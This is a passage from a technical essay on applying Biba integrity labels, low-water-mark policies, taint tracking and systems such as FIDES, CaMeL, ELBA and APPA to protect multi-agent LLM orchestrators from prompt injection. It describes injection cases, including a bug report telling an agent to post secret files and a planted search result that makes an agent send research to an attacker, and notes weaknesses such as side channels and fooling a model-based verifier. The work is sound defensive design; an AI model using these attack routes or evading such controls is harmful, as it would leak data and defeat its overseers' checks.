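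The researchers tested one version of each product and notified the vendors, who may have changed their software since. The test measured only the label, so it does not show whether a false label would change what an orchestrator does.

A company can protect its integrity labels by keeping them in the software's own records, where text in a report cannot alter them. A forged line in a report might still mislead the orchestrator's model, but it would not affect the program that checks the orchestrator's tool calls. A report's integrity level also depends on what the subagent read, so a genuine sender label is not enough to determine it. The web report is Low for this reason, even though it came from the subagent with merge rights.

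### Two levels or more

High and Low are enough if the only question is whether a report may influence protected actions. More levels help when some actions can do more damage than others. With GitHub's four levels, a company could let an outside contributor's bug report influence which team gets the bug but not whether to hold the release. However, more levels give people more labels to assign and more chances to get them wrong. They also help little when a subagent reads widely, because its report takes the lowest level of anything it has read.

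SAFEFLOW ranks trust in whole numbers, with 0 as the most trusted level, so higher numbers mean less trust, the reverse of Biba's levels. Each piece of information gets the same number as its source. An agent can read and act on information at its own level. It can read less trusted information but may not act on it without verification, and it cannot see more trusted information.

SAFEFLOW uses one number for both integrity and secrecy, so a less trusted agent cannot see more trusted information. SAFEFLOW argues that tracking integrity, confidentiality and availability separately would slow agents down and make them stop too often to ask for help. Biba accepted a similar simplification for people because he thought it impractical to separate trust not to disclose information from trust not to sabotage it, but he insisted that data have separate ranks for secrecy and integrity.

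Delegation shows why data needs separate confidentiality and integrity levels. Suppose SAFEFLOW assigns the orchestrator the number 0 and the subagent 2. The orchestrator's prompt inherits the 0, so the subagent cannot see its own instructions until SAFEFLOW's verifier has adjusted them. Biba's rules, by contrast, let a Low subagent read a High prompt freely. A single number also doesn't work for public but critical data, such as Biba's transport routes. At 0, the subagent cannot see the routes, and at 2, the orchestrator may not act on them.

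The verifier can resolve these deadlocks by changing the numbers. But Li and colleagues use a language model as the verifier and trust it more than any other part of the system, so an attacker who misleads it may get untrusted text relabelled as trusted.

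## The low-water mark: reading allowed, authority lowered afterwards

Biba's strict policy stops a High orchestrator from reading a report that software has labelled Low. His paper for MITRE also describes a *low-water mark* policy, which lets the orchestrator read the report but lowers the orchestrator's level when it does. The orchestrator's level is that of the least trusted thing it has read so far.

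Biba adapted the idea from secrecy systems, in which a program's secrecy level rose to match the most secret file it had opened. According to the textbook chapter *Multilevel Security*, the earliest such policy dates from 1967–8 and was part of ADEPT-50, a system for IBM mainframes.

### Biba's three axioms

In these axioms, il(s) is a subject's level before it reads something and il′(s) is its level immediately afterwards.

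| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.1 | s observes o ⇒ il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)} | A subject may read anything, but its level falls to that of the object if the object's is lower |
| A3.2 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may modify only objects at or below its current level |
| A3.3 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may invoke only subjects at or below its current level |

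The rules for writing and invoking are the same as in the strict policy, but a subject may read anything. After each read, the subject's level becomes the lower of its own level and the level of what it read, so reading can lower a subject's level but never raise it.

When two levels can't be ranked, "min" means the highest level that is at or below both. Under the strict policy, a logistics program could not open a budget file of the same class. Under the low-water mark policy it can, but it ends up with neither compartment and can no longer modify logistics files, even though the budget file was equally important.

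### Why a chain of agents cannot raise a text's level

Suppose two subagents and an orchestrator all start at High. The reader subagent writes a summary of a stranger's bug report to a file, and the checker subagent writes a corrected version. The orchestrator reads the corrected version and tries to hold the release.

| Agent | What it reads | Its level afterwards | What it tries to write |
|---|---|---|---|
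| Reader | bug report (Low) | min{High, Low} = Low | summary, which has to be Low |
| Checker | summary (Low) | min{High, Low} = Low | corrected summary, which has to be Low |
| Orchestrator | corrected summary (Low) | min{High, Low} = Low | release settings (High), so the software refuses |

Biba's theorem T3.1 covers chains of any length. Suppose there are objects o₁ to oₙ₊₁ and subjects s₁ to sₙ, and each subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and then modifies oᵢ₊₁. The theorem states that il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). The proof takes one link at a time:

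1. Immediately after sᵢ reads oᵢ, A3.1 gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
2. The subject may read other things before it writes, but its level can't rise, so the inequality still holds.
3. When it modifies oᵢ₊₁, A3.2 requires il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
4. Therefore il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ). Repeating this for every link gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

In the example, o₁ is the bug report and o₄ is the release settings. The theorem would require High ≤ Low, which is false, so the chain can't be completed. The strict policy gives the same guarantee but stops the chain earlier, when a High agent first tries to read something Low.

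The proof assumes that accesses happen one at a time. Agents often request several tool calls at once, so the software has to put them in order or record the level of the context that produced each one. If an orchestrator asks to read the report and hold the release in the same step, it chose the hold before it read the report, so the hold is legitimate, but a hold it requests in the next step is not.

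### Acting before reading

The order matters under this policy. Suppose the subagent has already left its report in a file, and the orchestrator can either read the report or hold the release first.

| | Read first | Hold first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | High | High |
| First step | reads the report and falls to Low | holds the release and stays High |
| Second step | tries to hold the release, and the software refuses | reads the report and falls to Low |
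| Outcome | it knows about the login flaw but cannot hold the release | the release is on hold whether or not there is a flaw |

Holding the release before reading the report is secure, since no stranger has influenced the decision. But the staff member asked for a hold only if the bug concerned security, and the orchestrator can't know that until it reads the report. If the report describes a misaligned button, the orchestrator can't then lift the hold, because that would also modify the release settings. A company might accept this as a precaution if someone is available each morning to release the sound versions.

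Reordering works properly only when the protected action doesn't depend on the report. If the staff member also wants to notify customers about Thursday's maintenance, the orchestrator can send the notice before reading anything from the tracker.

In a test task by Kravchenko and colleagues, the user asks an agent to review a public forum post, file a note that the review is complete, and send a routine company update. The user supplies the wording of both the note and the update. The agent can send the update before reading the post without any problem. It could also file the note before reading the post, but the note would then be false.

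A planner that knows which actions are independent could put them first. In a long task, though, the orchestrator often learns what it needs to do by reading reports, and by then it is too late to reorder anything.

The policy also lets attackers obstruct the company. A stranger whose text reaches the orchestrator can't make it email customers, but can stop it from emailing them for the rest of the session. The text doesn't need to persuade the model of anything, because the orchestrator loses authority just by reading it.

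### How quickly an orchestrator falls

An orchestrator with many subagents is likely to fall even if most of them read only trusted data. Suppose it starts 20 subagents and reads all their reports, and each subagent has an independent 10% chance of touching untrusted data. The orchestrator stays High only if none of them does:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The orchestrator keeps its authority through all 20 reports about 12% of the time. On average only two of the reports would be Low, but reading one is enough to lower its authority. After seven reports, the chance that it is still High is below half. For the orchestrator to have a 90% chance of staying High through all 20, the company would have to reduce each subagent's chance of returning a Low report to about 0.5%.

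The 10% is an assumption, and the result also depends on the subagents touching untrusted data independently of one another. If they all used the same search tool, they might all touch untrusted data or all avoid it, and the orchestrator could stay High up to 90% of the time. This suggests giving the untrusted reading to as few subagents as possible. It also helps to read the High reports first and take whatever actions they justify before opening the others.

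### Restarting an orchestrator that has disabled itself

Biba thought his low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". Each read can change what a program is allowed to modify, so a program can accidentally lose access to something it needs for its work. He considered this serious because the only way to recover is to restart the program. Under the strict policy, the program is refused the read but keeps its authority and can carry on.

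*Multilevel Security* describes a similar dilemma with secrecy labels that rise as a program reads. A workstation policy of this kind failed because the labels rose too far too fast when the system tracked them correctly, and some forbidden flows got through when the labels rose more slowly. An agent's owner is similarly tempted to ignore some of what the agent has read when lowering its authority.

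For an orchestrator, the obvious restart is a new session with an empty context. Whether the new orchestrator deserves a High level depends on what it reads next:

- If it receives only the staff member's request and other High data, it is High, but it knows nothing about the login flaw. This kind of restart is useful for the next task and doesn't help to finish the current one.
- If it reads notes that the old orchestrator made after its fall, it falls too. The old orchestrator was Low when it wrote them, so A3.2 requires the notes to be Low.
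- If it reads a plan that the old orchestrator saved while still High, it can stay High. The plan remains reliable because the old orchestrator could no longer alter it after falling.

Labelling the later notes High would break the theorem's guarantee. The bug report would still influence the release, through the old orchestrator, then the notes, then the new orchestrator. Calling the new session a restart makes no difference, because the old orchestrator is just another intermediary.

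When software shortens a long conversation by replacing it with a summary, the new context should also keep the old one's integrity level.

A Low orchestrator also can't start its own High replacement, because A3.3 forbids invoking upwards. A person or a High scheduling program has to start it, using a prompt that the Low orchestrator didn't write. Otherwise the orchestrator could regain its authority at any time.

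### Lowering the object instead, or only keeping a record

Biba described two variants that don't refuse the final write. One lowers the level of the object as well as the subject:

- when s observes o, il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)};
- when s modifies o, il′(o) = min{il(s), il(o)}.

Under these rules, an orchestrator that has read the bug report can still hold the release, but the release settings become Low. A High program that later reads them also becomes Low. Biba warned that careless behaviour could reduce every subject and object to the lowest level, and he thought the variant unsuitable for computer systems. The variant makes improper changes apparent but doesn't prevent them.

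Lowering the label afterwards might be enough for a draft that a person will check before anybody uses it. It doesn't help with an email to customers, because marking the email channel Low doesn't recall a message that has already been sent.

The audit variant doesn't enforce anything. Each subject and object has a *current corruption level*, cl, which the system updates with the same two formulas:

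- when s observes o, cl′(s) = min{cl(s), cl(o)};
- when s modifies o, cl′(o) = min{cl(s), cl(o)}.

An object's corruption level is the lowest level of any information that could have been used to modify it. If the orchestrator holds a release after reading a stranger's bug report, the record shows only that the stranger may have influenced the decision. Biba noted that a detailed trace of the data a program actually used could make the corruption level more precise, but nobody can yet produce a reliable one for a language model.

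A company could reasonably use the audit variant for actions it can reverse. It could also run the audit variant for a few weeks before enforcing the low-water mark, to measure how often its orchestrator's integrity level would drop. The measured rate would replace the 10% assumed in the earlier calculation.

### LOMAC and the broken pipe

Programmers have built the low-water mark policy into ordinary operating systems. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on for Linux that divides a computer into two levels. System files are high, while users' files and network connections are low. A high process that reads from a low file or the network becomes low, and so does every process it starts afterwards. LOMAC never raises a process's level.

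LOMAC can't distinguish a process that still works properly after reading low-integrity data from one that has been compromised, so it treats both the same way. An agent's owner likewise can't tell whether the agent has been compromised after it reads a stranger's text.

The policy can go unnoticed when its levels suit the way people work. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the computer of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him. The scientist didn't notice for 11 days, although he used the machine only lightly. LOMAC's boundary is roughly the one Linux already has between the administrator's files and everyone else's, so LOMAC mostly refuses things that Linux would have refused anyway. An orchestrator that mainly reads outsiders' text and then takes protected actions would meet refusals much sooner.

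Early versions of LOMAC caused one conspicuous failure. Linux users often join two programs with a *pipe*, a channel that passes the output of one to the other. Fraser's *LWM* (2000), a message to developers of the TrustedBSD operating system, describes joining a program that lists running processes to one that displays text a page at a time. Both programs and the pipe started high. The listing program read some low system data and became low, so LOMAC stopped it from writing to the high pipe, and the display program showed nothing.

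This is *self-revocation*, in which a program does something permitted and thereby loses access to something it was already using. According to Stanford's course notes on LOMAC, ordinary programs don't declare in advance that they will read low-integrity data, and operating systems usually check permission only when a program opens a file. Programs therefore have no reason to expect a refusal later.

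A subagent call can fail in the same way. Suppose the orchestrator and subagent both start High, as they must for the subagent to return a message. The subagent reads a public bug report and falls to Low. Under A3.3 it can no longer invoke the orchestrator, so its report never arrives, and the orchestrator may wait for it indefinitely.

Fraser's solution was to treat all the processes in a *process group*, the set of programs that a user starts with one command, as a single subject. When one process becomes low, the whole group does, and data can continue through the pipe because the processes at both ends are low. This worked for pipelines that users typed but caused problems with some scheduled jobs, and a later version gave pipes their own levels. In both versions, a process that receives low data through a pipe still becomes low.

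With agents, the group solution would lower the orchestrator and the other 19 subagents as soon as any one subagent read something untrusted. That subagent's report could then reach the orchestrator, but the orchestrator would lose its authority before the report arrived, even if it would have discarded the report unread. For large groups, it seems better to give each report its own label and lower the orchestrator only when it reads one. The software would need to store the report somewhere Low and tell the orchestrator that it was ready without passing on anything the subagent wrote.

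LOMAC also has a short list of trusted programs whose level it never lowers. One of them, pump, changes a computer's network settings on instructions from a remote server. Fraser acknowledges that this is essentially what LOMAC exists to prevent, but the computer depends on pump. If an attacker took over a trusted program running at the high level, LOMAC would not stop it from damaging high-level files.

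An orchestrator that acts on outsiders' reports does much the same job as pump, so its owner may want to exempt it too. The exemption is easier to justify for pump because it is a small, narrow-purpose program that people can inspect. An exempt orchestrator would keep its full authority after reading a stranger's instructions, which is the original problem.

Adding levels makes each fall smaller but makes the system harder to use. Early versions of LOMAC supported more than two levels, and one useful arrangement had three, but users had to run one text editor for middle-level files and another for low ones, and choose the right one. A company with several levels might similarly need several orchestrators, and somebody would have to decide which one should receive each task.

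### Refusing the read early

Denying a program access partway through a job can be worse than denying it at the start. Sze, Mital and Sekar point out in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (2014) that most programs cope when they can't open a file but are unprepared for a refusal when reading or writing one that is already open. They may crash or leave an output file half-written.

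Their approach moves the refusal earlier, to when a process tries to open a lower-integrity file. Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes the resulting Linux add-on, developed at Stony Brook University. SRFD tracks what each process is using and refuses to open the file if lowering the process's integrity would cut off any of it. Otherwise, the process may open the file, and its integrity falls as usual. SRFD follows the actual movement of information instead of relying on process groups, so it can also handle sockets, the channels programs use to communicate over a network. Sze and colleagues report that it slows programs by a few percent.

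Suppose an orchestrator is sending emails in batches of 500 to tell 5,000 customers about a login flaw that the company has already confirmed. After the fourth batch, it reads a new bug report and falls to Low. Under the plain low-water mark policy, the remaining 3,000 customers never get the email. A system like SRFD would refuse to let the orchestrator read the bug report until it had sent the last batch.

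This is harder to arrange for agents than for ordinary programs. An operating system tracks which files a process has open, but an orchestrator's unfinished work may exist only as a plan in its context. The software can't be expected to work out from that text that six more batches are due. The company could have the orchestrator declare a job before starting it, or provide one tool that sends all the batches. The tool could keep its own High level and finish the job even if the orchestrator's level fell in the meantime, provided it took no further instructions from the orchestrator.

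APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, also looks ahead. Before running a call, it computes the label that the call would produce:

c_τ(L) = L ∧ d_τ

Here L is the agent's current label, d_τ is the label that tool τ's result is expected to contribute, and ∧ takes the more restrictive of the two in each respect. For integrity alone, this is Biba's A3.1 calculated in advance. If the call would lower the agent's label, APPA runs it only after the agent explicitly accepts the lower label.

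The orchestrator therefore learns, while it is still High, that opening the bug report will remove its right to hold releases. It can finish other protected actions first, or have a child agent open the report and be lowered instead. If it accepts the loss, no untrusted text has influenced that choice. SRFD refuses a read that would interrupt something, whereas APPA leaves the decision to the agent, which may know about plans that aren't visible to the software but may also choose badly.

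Checking in advance also catches tools that read and act in a single call. For example, a tool might fetch the newest bug report and email it to all customers. If the software checked only the orchestrator's current level, it would find High and allow the call, and customers would receive a stranger's text before the orchestrator's level dropped. APPA checks the level expected after the drop, finds Low, and refuses the call before the tool reads or sends anything. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that checking only the current label can miss such cases. Their own example is about secrecy, with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company.

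The forecast depends on how accurately the tool is described, so APPA also checks the actual result before adding it to the agent's context, in case it is less trusted than expected. This check protects the agent's later actions but can't undo what the tool has already done. Fraser reports a related weakness in early versions of LOMAC. They checked one copy of a file's name but let Linux use another, so a program could change the name between the check and the use. Fraser fixed this by giving Linux the copy LOMAC had checked.

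Once an agent's level is too low for an action, further reading cannot make that action permissible. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for APPA, and it follows from A3.1, since a read can only lower the level or leave it unchanged. If a Low report seems doubtful, an orchestrator might sensibly ask three more subagents to confirm it. Their agreement may be good evidence that the login flaw exists, but it doesn't restore the orchestrator's authority to hold the release. A trusted person or mechanism outside the orchestrator has to approve the action or raise the data's level.

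Kravchenko and colleagues also put a limit on the number of times a label can fall. An APPA label consists of a set of people allowed to see the data and a level of trust. Each fall removes at least one person or lowers the trust by at least one step. With |U| possible readers and |T| levels of trust, there can be at most

|U| + |T| − 1

falls. (Software that starts every agent at an extra level above the others adds one more.) A company with 50 possible readers and four levels of trust would see no more than 53 falls in a session, however many reports its orchestrator read.

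If we ignore secrecy, an orchestrator's integrity level can fall at most |T| − 1 times. An orchestrator with only High and Low can fall once, after which it can no longer take any protected action.

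## Labelling each value so the orchestrator can use a report without reading it

Under the low-water mark policy, an agent has a single level, and one Low report lowers it for the rest of the session. *Taint tracking* labels each value separately and marks everything computed from a Low value as Low. The orchestrator can then use a report without reading it by passing a tool an *opaque reference*, a name that the software replaces with the report's text when the tool runs. The text never enters the orchestrator's context, so the orchestrator stays High.

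In the earlier example of 20 subagents, about two reports were Low on average, and the orchestrator lost its authority if it read either one. With a label on each value, it could read the 18 High reports and leave the two Low ones unread.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Simon Willison proposed this arrangement for language models in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes the pattern as dividing an agent into a privileged model, which has tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but has no tools. The two models communicate only through opaque references.

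Suppose the staff member asks for an email to the security team that summarises a particular bug report:

1. The privileged model requests the bug report. The software stores the text and gives the model only a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and writes a summary, which the software stores as VAR2.
4. The privileged model calls the email tool with the security team's address and VAR2 as the body.
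5. The software replaces VAR2 with the summary and sends the email.

A note hidden in the bug report may still cause the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary. But that model can't send anything, and the note never reaches the privileged model, so the attacker controls at most the body of an email that the staff member asked for.

The software must choose the names itself, because a subagent could put an attacker's claim into a name, as it could into a file name.

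### CaMeL writes the program before it reads anything

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on the Dual LLM pattern. According to Girrens and Wang, its privileged model turns the user's request into a program. The program calls the tools and uses the quarantined model wherever it needs to interpret text. The privileged model finishes the program before any tool runs, so nothing in the bug tracker can add a step to it.

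A fixed program can still pass on bad data, such as an attacker's account number in an invoice. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to each value, showing where the value came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but Hardy used that word for access tokens.) Before each tool call, the software checks the records against that tool's policy. A payment tool's policy might require the account number to come from the company's list of suppliers.

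Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple ranking of levels can't. But CaMeL's security depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool, while Biba's model has one rule for all tools.

### FIDES hides only what would lower the orchestrator

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its orchestrator plans one step at a time and sees the results of its tools. FIDES hides part of a result only if reading it would lower the orchestrator's level. For a bug report, it might show the entry number and filing time but replace the description with a reference. The orchestrator could then sort the reports by date without help from another model.

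FIDES gives the orchestrator two ways to use hidden text. It can ask an isolated model that has no tools a question about the text, and the software stores the answer under a new name with a Low label. It can also read the text directly, but then the low-water mark rule lowers the orchestrator's own label to Low. The orchestrator therefore keeps its label unless it has to read something, and it can finish many tasks without doing so.

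FIDES also labels the decision to call a tool separately from the values that go into the call. If a High orchestrator sends a sealed report to the security team, the labels are:

il(call) = High, il(recipient) = High, il(body) = Low

In FIDES, the policy for sending a message can require a High decision and a High recipient while accepting a Low body. A stranger's bug report can then reach the security team, but the stranger can't redirect the message. With a single label for the whole call, the software would have to use the lowest of the three labels and might refuse to send the message.

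In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid each transaction's subject line, which was Low, and showed the amount and date, which it treated as High. The agent decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject line, which broke no rule. But if outsiders can choose a transaction's amount, the amount shouldn't be High, because a stranger could use it to trigger the password change. For these tests, the researchers marked a field Low only if an attack in their benchmark used it. A company would instead need to check who can write each field.

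### The level of a model's output

As with a subagent's report, the output of any model call takes the lowest level among the inputs:

il(output) = min{il(x₁), …, il(xₙ)}

Here x₁ to xₙ are everything the model received. Similarly, in FIDES a tool's result takes the lowest level among the decision to call the tool, the arguments and any stored data the tool reads.

Papers differ on whether trusted data goes at the top or the bottom of the order. Costa and colleagues place trusted data below untrusted data, so they combine labels by taking the higher one, and an agent's label rises when it reads a stranger's text. Kravchenko and colleagues place trusted data at the top and take the lower label, as Biba did. The difference is only in notation. When Costa and colleagues raise a label from trusted to untrusted, the integrity level falls in Biba's terms.

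### Subagents that keep their tools

The quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern is a very limited subagent. It can summarise a bug report, but it can't search the tracker for duplicates or run a test to see whether the bug is real.

ELBA, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control*, allows more. Its agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. A checker rejects any program whose type doesn't match what the developer has allowed. An agent's program can start a subagent, which gets the same policy as its parent or a stricter one.

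To track integrity, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library called LIO. LIO keeps a current label for each running computation, lowers its integrity when the computation reads untrusted data, and checks it before each write. This is the low-water mark policy. But LIO also has a function, toLabeled, that runs part of a program in isolation. With the software company's agents, it would work like this:

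1. The High orchestrator starts a subagent inside toLabeled.
2. The subagent reads the public tracker, and its own level falls to Low.
3. The subagent keeps its tools, and LIO checks each call against its current level. It can continue searching the tracker, but it can't hold a release.
4. When the subagent finishes, the software seals its report and labels it Low.
5. The orchestrator receives the sealed report and is still High.
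6. The orchestrator can pass the report to a tool that accepts sealed values, or open it and fall to Low.

In the paper's example, a subagent drafts a direct message. The outer agent passes the sealed draft, without reading it, to a tool that checks the recipient and the label before sending the message.

ELBA suits ordinary subagents better than the Dual LLM pattern does because the subagent keeps its tools. But it also has a larger trusted base, since it relies on every tool's interface to check labels correctly, whereas a model without tools can't misuse them.

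APPA, from Kravchenko and colleagues, isolates untrusted reading in *child branches*. The agent starts a child with a copy of its conversation so far, and the child inherits its current level. The child's level can then fall without affecting the parent's. A branch can end in three ways:

- The parent discards the child and keeps its own level.
- The child returns an ordinary value. If reading it would lower the parent, the parent must first agree to the lower level.
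- The child returns a value through a registered check that cleans it or restricts its form. Whether the parent may then trust the value is a question of endorsement.

In the second case, the parent's integrity level becomes min{il(parent), il(value)}, as if it had read the value directly. The branch is still useful, because the child may have read fifty bug reports and found nothing worth returning. But ELBA's orchestrator can also pass on a Low result and remain High.

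Discarding a child doesn't undo what it did, so a comment it posted in the tracker stays there. APPA keeps a record of such actions that all branches share, so an agent can't get around a rule such as "send only one notice" by sending one from a branch, discarding the branch, and then sending another.

### Passing on the bug report and acting on it

Suppose the staff member asks the orchestrator to file the subagent's report as a ticket for the security team, and to hold the release if the bug concerns security. The report is Low and sealed.

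| What the orchestrator does | Level of the decision | Level of the text it supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the sealed report as a ticket | High | Low | allowed, if tickets may contain Low text |
| Emails the sealed report to customers | High | Low | refused, because customer emails require High text |
| Opens the report, then holds the release | Low | Low | refused, because a hold requires a High decision |
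| Holds the release without opening the report | High | High | allowed, but the report had no part in the decision |

The orchestrator can file the ticket without reading the report because the steps are the same whatever the report contains. Costa and colleagues call such a task *data independent*, meaning that one sequence of tool calls and one final response are right for all the data the agent might find. The hold is *data dependent*. A login flaw and a misaligned button require different actions, so the orchestrator has to learn something from the report before it can choose an action.

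The ticket must keep its Low label because the opaque reference protects only the orchestrator, and whoever opens the ticket will read the stranger's words. Another High agent would face the same choice between not reading the ticket and losing authority.

Filing the ticket creates an *explicit flow*, in which the report's text, or something computed from it, ends up in the destination. Holding the release because of the report creates an *implicit flow*, in which the report determines whether the release settings change, but none of its text goes into them.

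*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of untrusted text as implicit if replacing the text with something neutral would change whether the agent calls a tool, or the arguments it uses, even though none of the text appears in those arguments. In one of the paper's examples, an agent normally searches the web and then runs some code. An attacker plants a search result describing a "compliance" procedure, and the agent sends its research to the attacker's server instead. The influence is implicit because the call that sends the research doesn't repeat the attacker's instructions.

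FIDES and ELBA account for an implicit flow that passes through the orchestrator. Once the orchestrator opens the report, its level falls, so its later decisions are Low too. A program written in advance needs a further check. Suppose the privileged model writes this step before anyone has read the tracker:

*If the quarantined model classes the report as a security bug, hold the release.*

The stranger can't alter the program but can determine whether it holds the release. To prevent this, the software must give any action inside the "if" a level no higher than that of the condition:

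il(action) ≤ min{il(program), il(condition)}

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, checks for this kind of dependence before it runs anything. Its planner writes in a restricted language that makes every branch visible, and the software rejects any plan in which a High action depends on Low data. If the company required High integrity for holds, SPA would therefore reject the conditional hold and shut out honest bug reports, as the strict policy does.

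How much this limits an agent depends on its job. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in simulated applications. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of office workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but about 43% of tasks in both banking and the messaging service Slack. An office assistant can pass text along unread more often than a banking agent, which frequently has to act on what it finds.

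For data-dependent tasks, Costa and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question and open only the answer. The answer is still labelled Low, and someone has to decide whether it may trigger a hold.

### What outsiders can learn without seeing the text

Implicit flows can also leak secrets. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which rules out forbidden explicit flows of secret data. They don't claim *non-interference*, the stronger property that secret data makes no difference to anything an outsider can observe. They consider it too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

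Suppose the orchestrator reads a confidential security assessment and posts a standard thank-you comment in the public tracker only if the bug is serious. The comment contains no secret, but anyone who knows the rule can tell whether the bug is serious. A loop that posts one public message for each affected customer can reveal more, because an observer can count the messages. If anywhere from 0 to 1,000 customers could be affected, the count could reveal up to log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10 bits.

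A *side channel* reveals information through an incidental property of a program's behaviour, such as how long it takes. Costa and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover two side channels, timing and the length of network packets. A program written in advance, like CaMeL's, can have the same weakness, since its running time may depend on the secrets it processes. Labels on values don't prevent this, because the observer never handles a labelled value.

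Side channels can affect integrity too. The orchestrator may notice that a subagent crashed, took ten minutes, or returned 40 sealed reports when it usually returns three. A stranger could have caused any of these through what they filed in the tracker. If the orchestrator then skips the tracker and goes ahead with the release, the stranger has influenced a protected action even though the orchestrator opened no reports. This is much weaker than prompt injection, because a crash can't carry an instruction such as "email customers". The company could reduce the risk further by having the software return results at a fixed time and treat every failure the same way.

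### Labels that spread too far

The minimum rule labels many harmless outputs Low. If the quarantined model reads nine staff notes and one stranger's bug report, and the orchestrator queries it for the release date, the answer is Low because the bug report was in the context, even though the date probably came from a staff note. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent lowered its own integrity by listing the channels in a Slack workspace, although the user had already named the channel it needed.

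The simplest remedy is to give each model call less to read. The software could ask about the staff notes in one call and the bug report in another, so that the answer about the notes stays High. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it doesn't help when the task is to compare documents, such as finding the most serious of fifty bug reports.

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui and colleagues try to narrow the label itself. According to Costa and colleagues, this method identifies which messages influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. If the stranger's bug report didn't affect the release date, the second response comes entirely from staff notes and can be labelled High.

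This weakens the guarantee. No sentence from the bug report can enter the second answer directly, because the model no longer sees the report. But the method chose which messages to keep by examining how the model behaved with the report present, so a stranger might be able to write a bug report that makes the method drop an important staff note. The risk would be greater in a system that relabelled the original answer instead of regenerating it, because any mistake about influence could then give a stranger's text a High label.

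Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint instead examines an agent's logs after the agent has finished. For each consequential tool call, it searches the arguments for a unique marker that it added to the untrusted source, then for wording shared with the source, and then for similar meaning, which lets it recognise a paraphrase. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the untrusted text. NeuroTaint can therefore clear a call that the minimum rule would have marked Low.

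But it can't prevent the call, because the agent has already made it. Its verdict also depends on similarity thresholds and another model's judgement. Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios they had constructed, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms.

That is a useful result for an audit but would be a poor basis for granting authority. If each attack had an independent 6.5% chance of going unnoticed, there would be about a 74% chance of missing at least one of 20 attacks. Attackers who knew how NeuroTaint worked could presumably evade it more often.

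In the same test, FIDES missed 92 real flows and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms are expected because FIDES is designed to block calls that untrusted text might have influenced, whether or not it did. The misses are harder to interpret because they include implicit flows, which FIDES should account for by lowering the agent's level when it reads untrusted text. Cai and colleagues describe their version of FIDES as using source and destination labels and known paths between tools, so the comparison may not reflect the full system.

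### What developers can use now

As of June 2026, Microsoft offered FIDES as an experimental, Python-only feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model and gives it references to them instead. The main model can send the hidden text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and answers one request at a time. Microsoft says quarantined subagents that work over several turns are possible but not included in this release. The release is therefore close to the Dual LLM pattern and lacks the tool-using subagents of ELBA.

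Microsoft's documentation gives an example much like the software company's. A stranger files a public bug report with instructions for an agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. With hiding turned on, the instructions never reach the main model. If a developer turns hiding off, the model may read the file, but the software then blocks the comment because the agent's context contains private data. Microsoft acknowledges that labels can spread too far in this mode. Once a stranger's text enters the main context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text.

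The documentation is less clear about unlabelled data. Narisetty and colleagues reported that the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted. Microsoft's default is to trust unlabelled content but distrust the output of an unlabelled tool. But another passage in the documentation says that the output of such a tool takes the combined label of its inputs, so a web page could be marked trusted because the search query that found it was trusted. Until Microsoft resolves this, developers would be wise to label every tool that fetches outside data.

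Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Developers have to turn it on, and it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. The feature keeps one label for the whole context and updates it after each tool result, so it is closer to the low-water mark than to labels on single values.

GitHub's tool server can supply some of the labels. It marks files and bug reports from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted, so a customer's email pasted into a private bug report would count as trusted. For other suppliers' tools, Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds labels, but someone must still describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and choose or write a policy.

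ELBA's code is also public. But to get ELBA's full guarantee, a company would have to write the whole agent system in Haskell, including the ordinary code around the agents, because the type checker can't enforce rules on code written in other languages.

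## Endorsement: when a low-integrity report may be treated as trusted

With opaque references, the orchestrator can file a sealed bug report as a ticket and stay High, but it can't hold a release because of the report's contents. For that, somebody has to vouch for the report. *Endorsement* is a deliberate decision by a trusted person or mechanism to raise the integrity level of data. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. In symbols, endorsement is a step at which

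il(output) > min{il(x₁), …, il(xₙ)}

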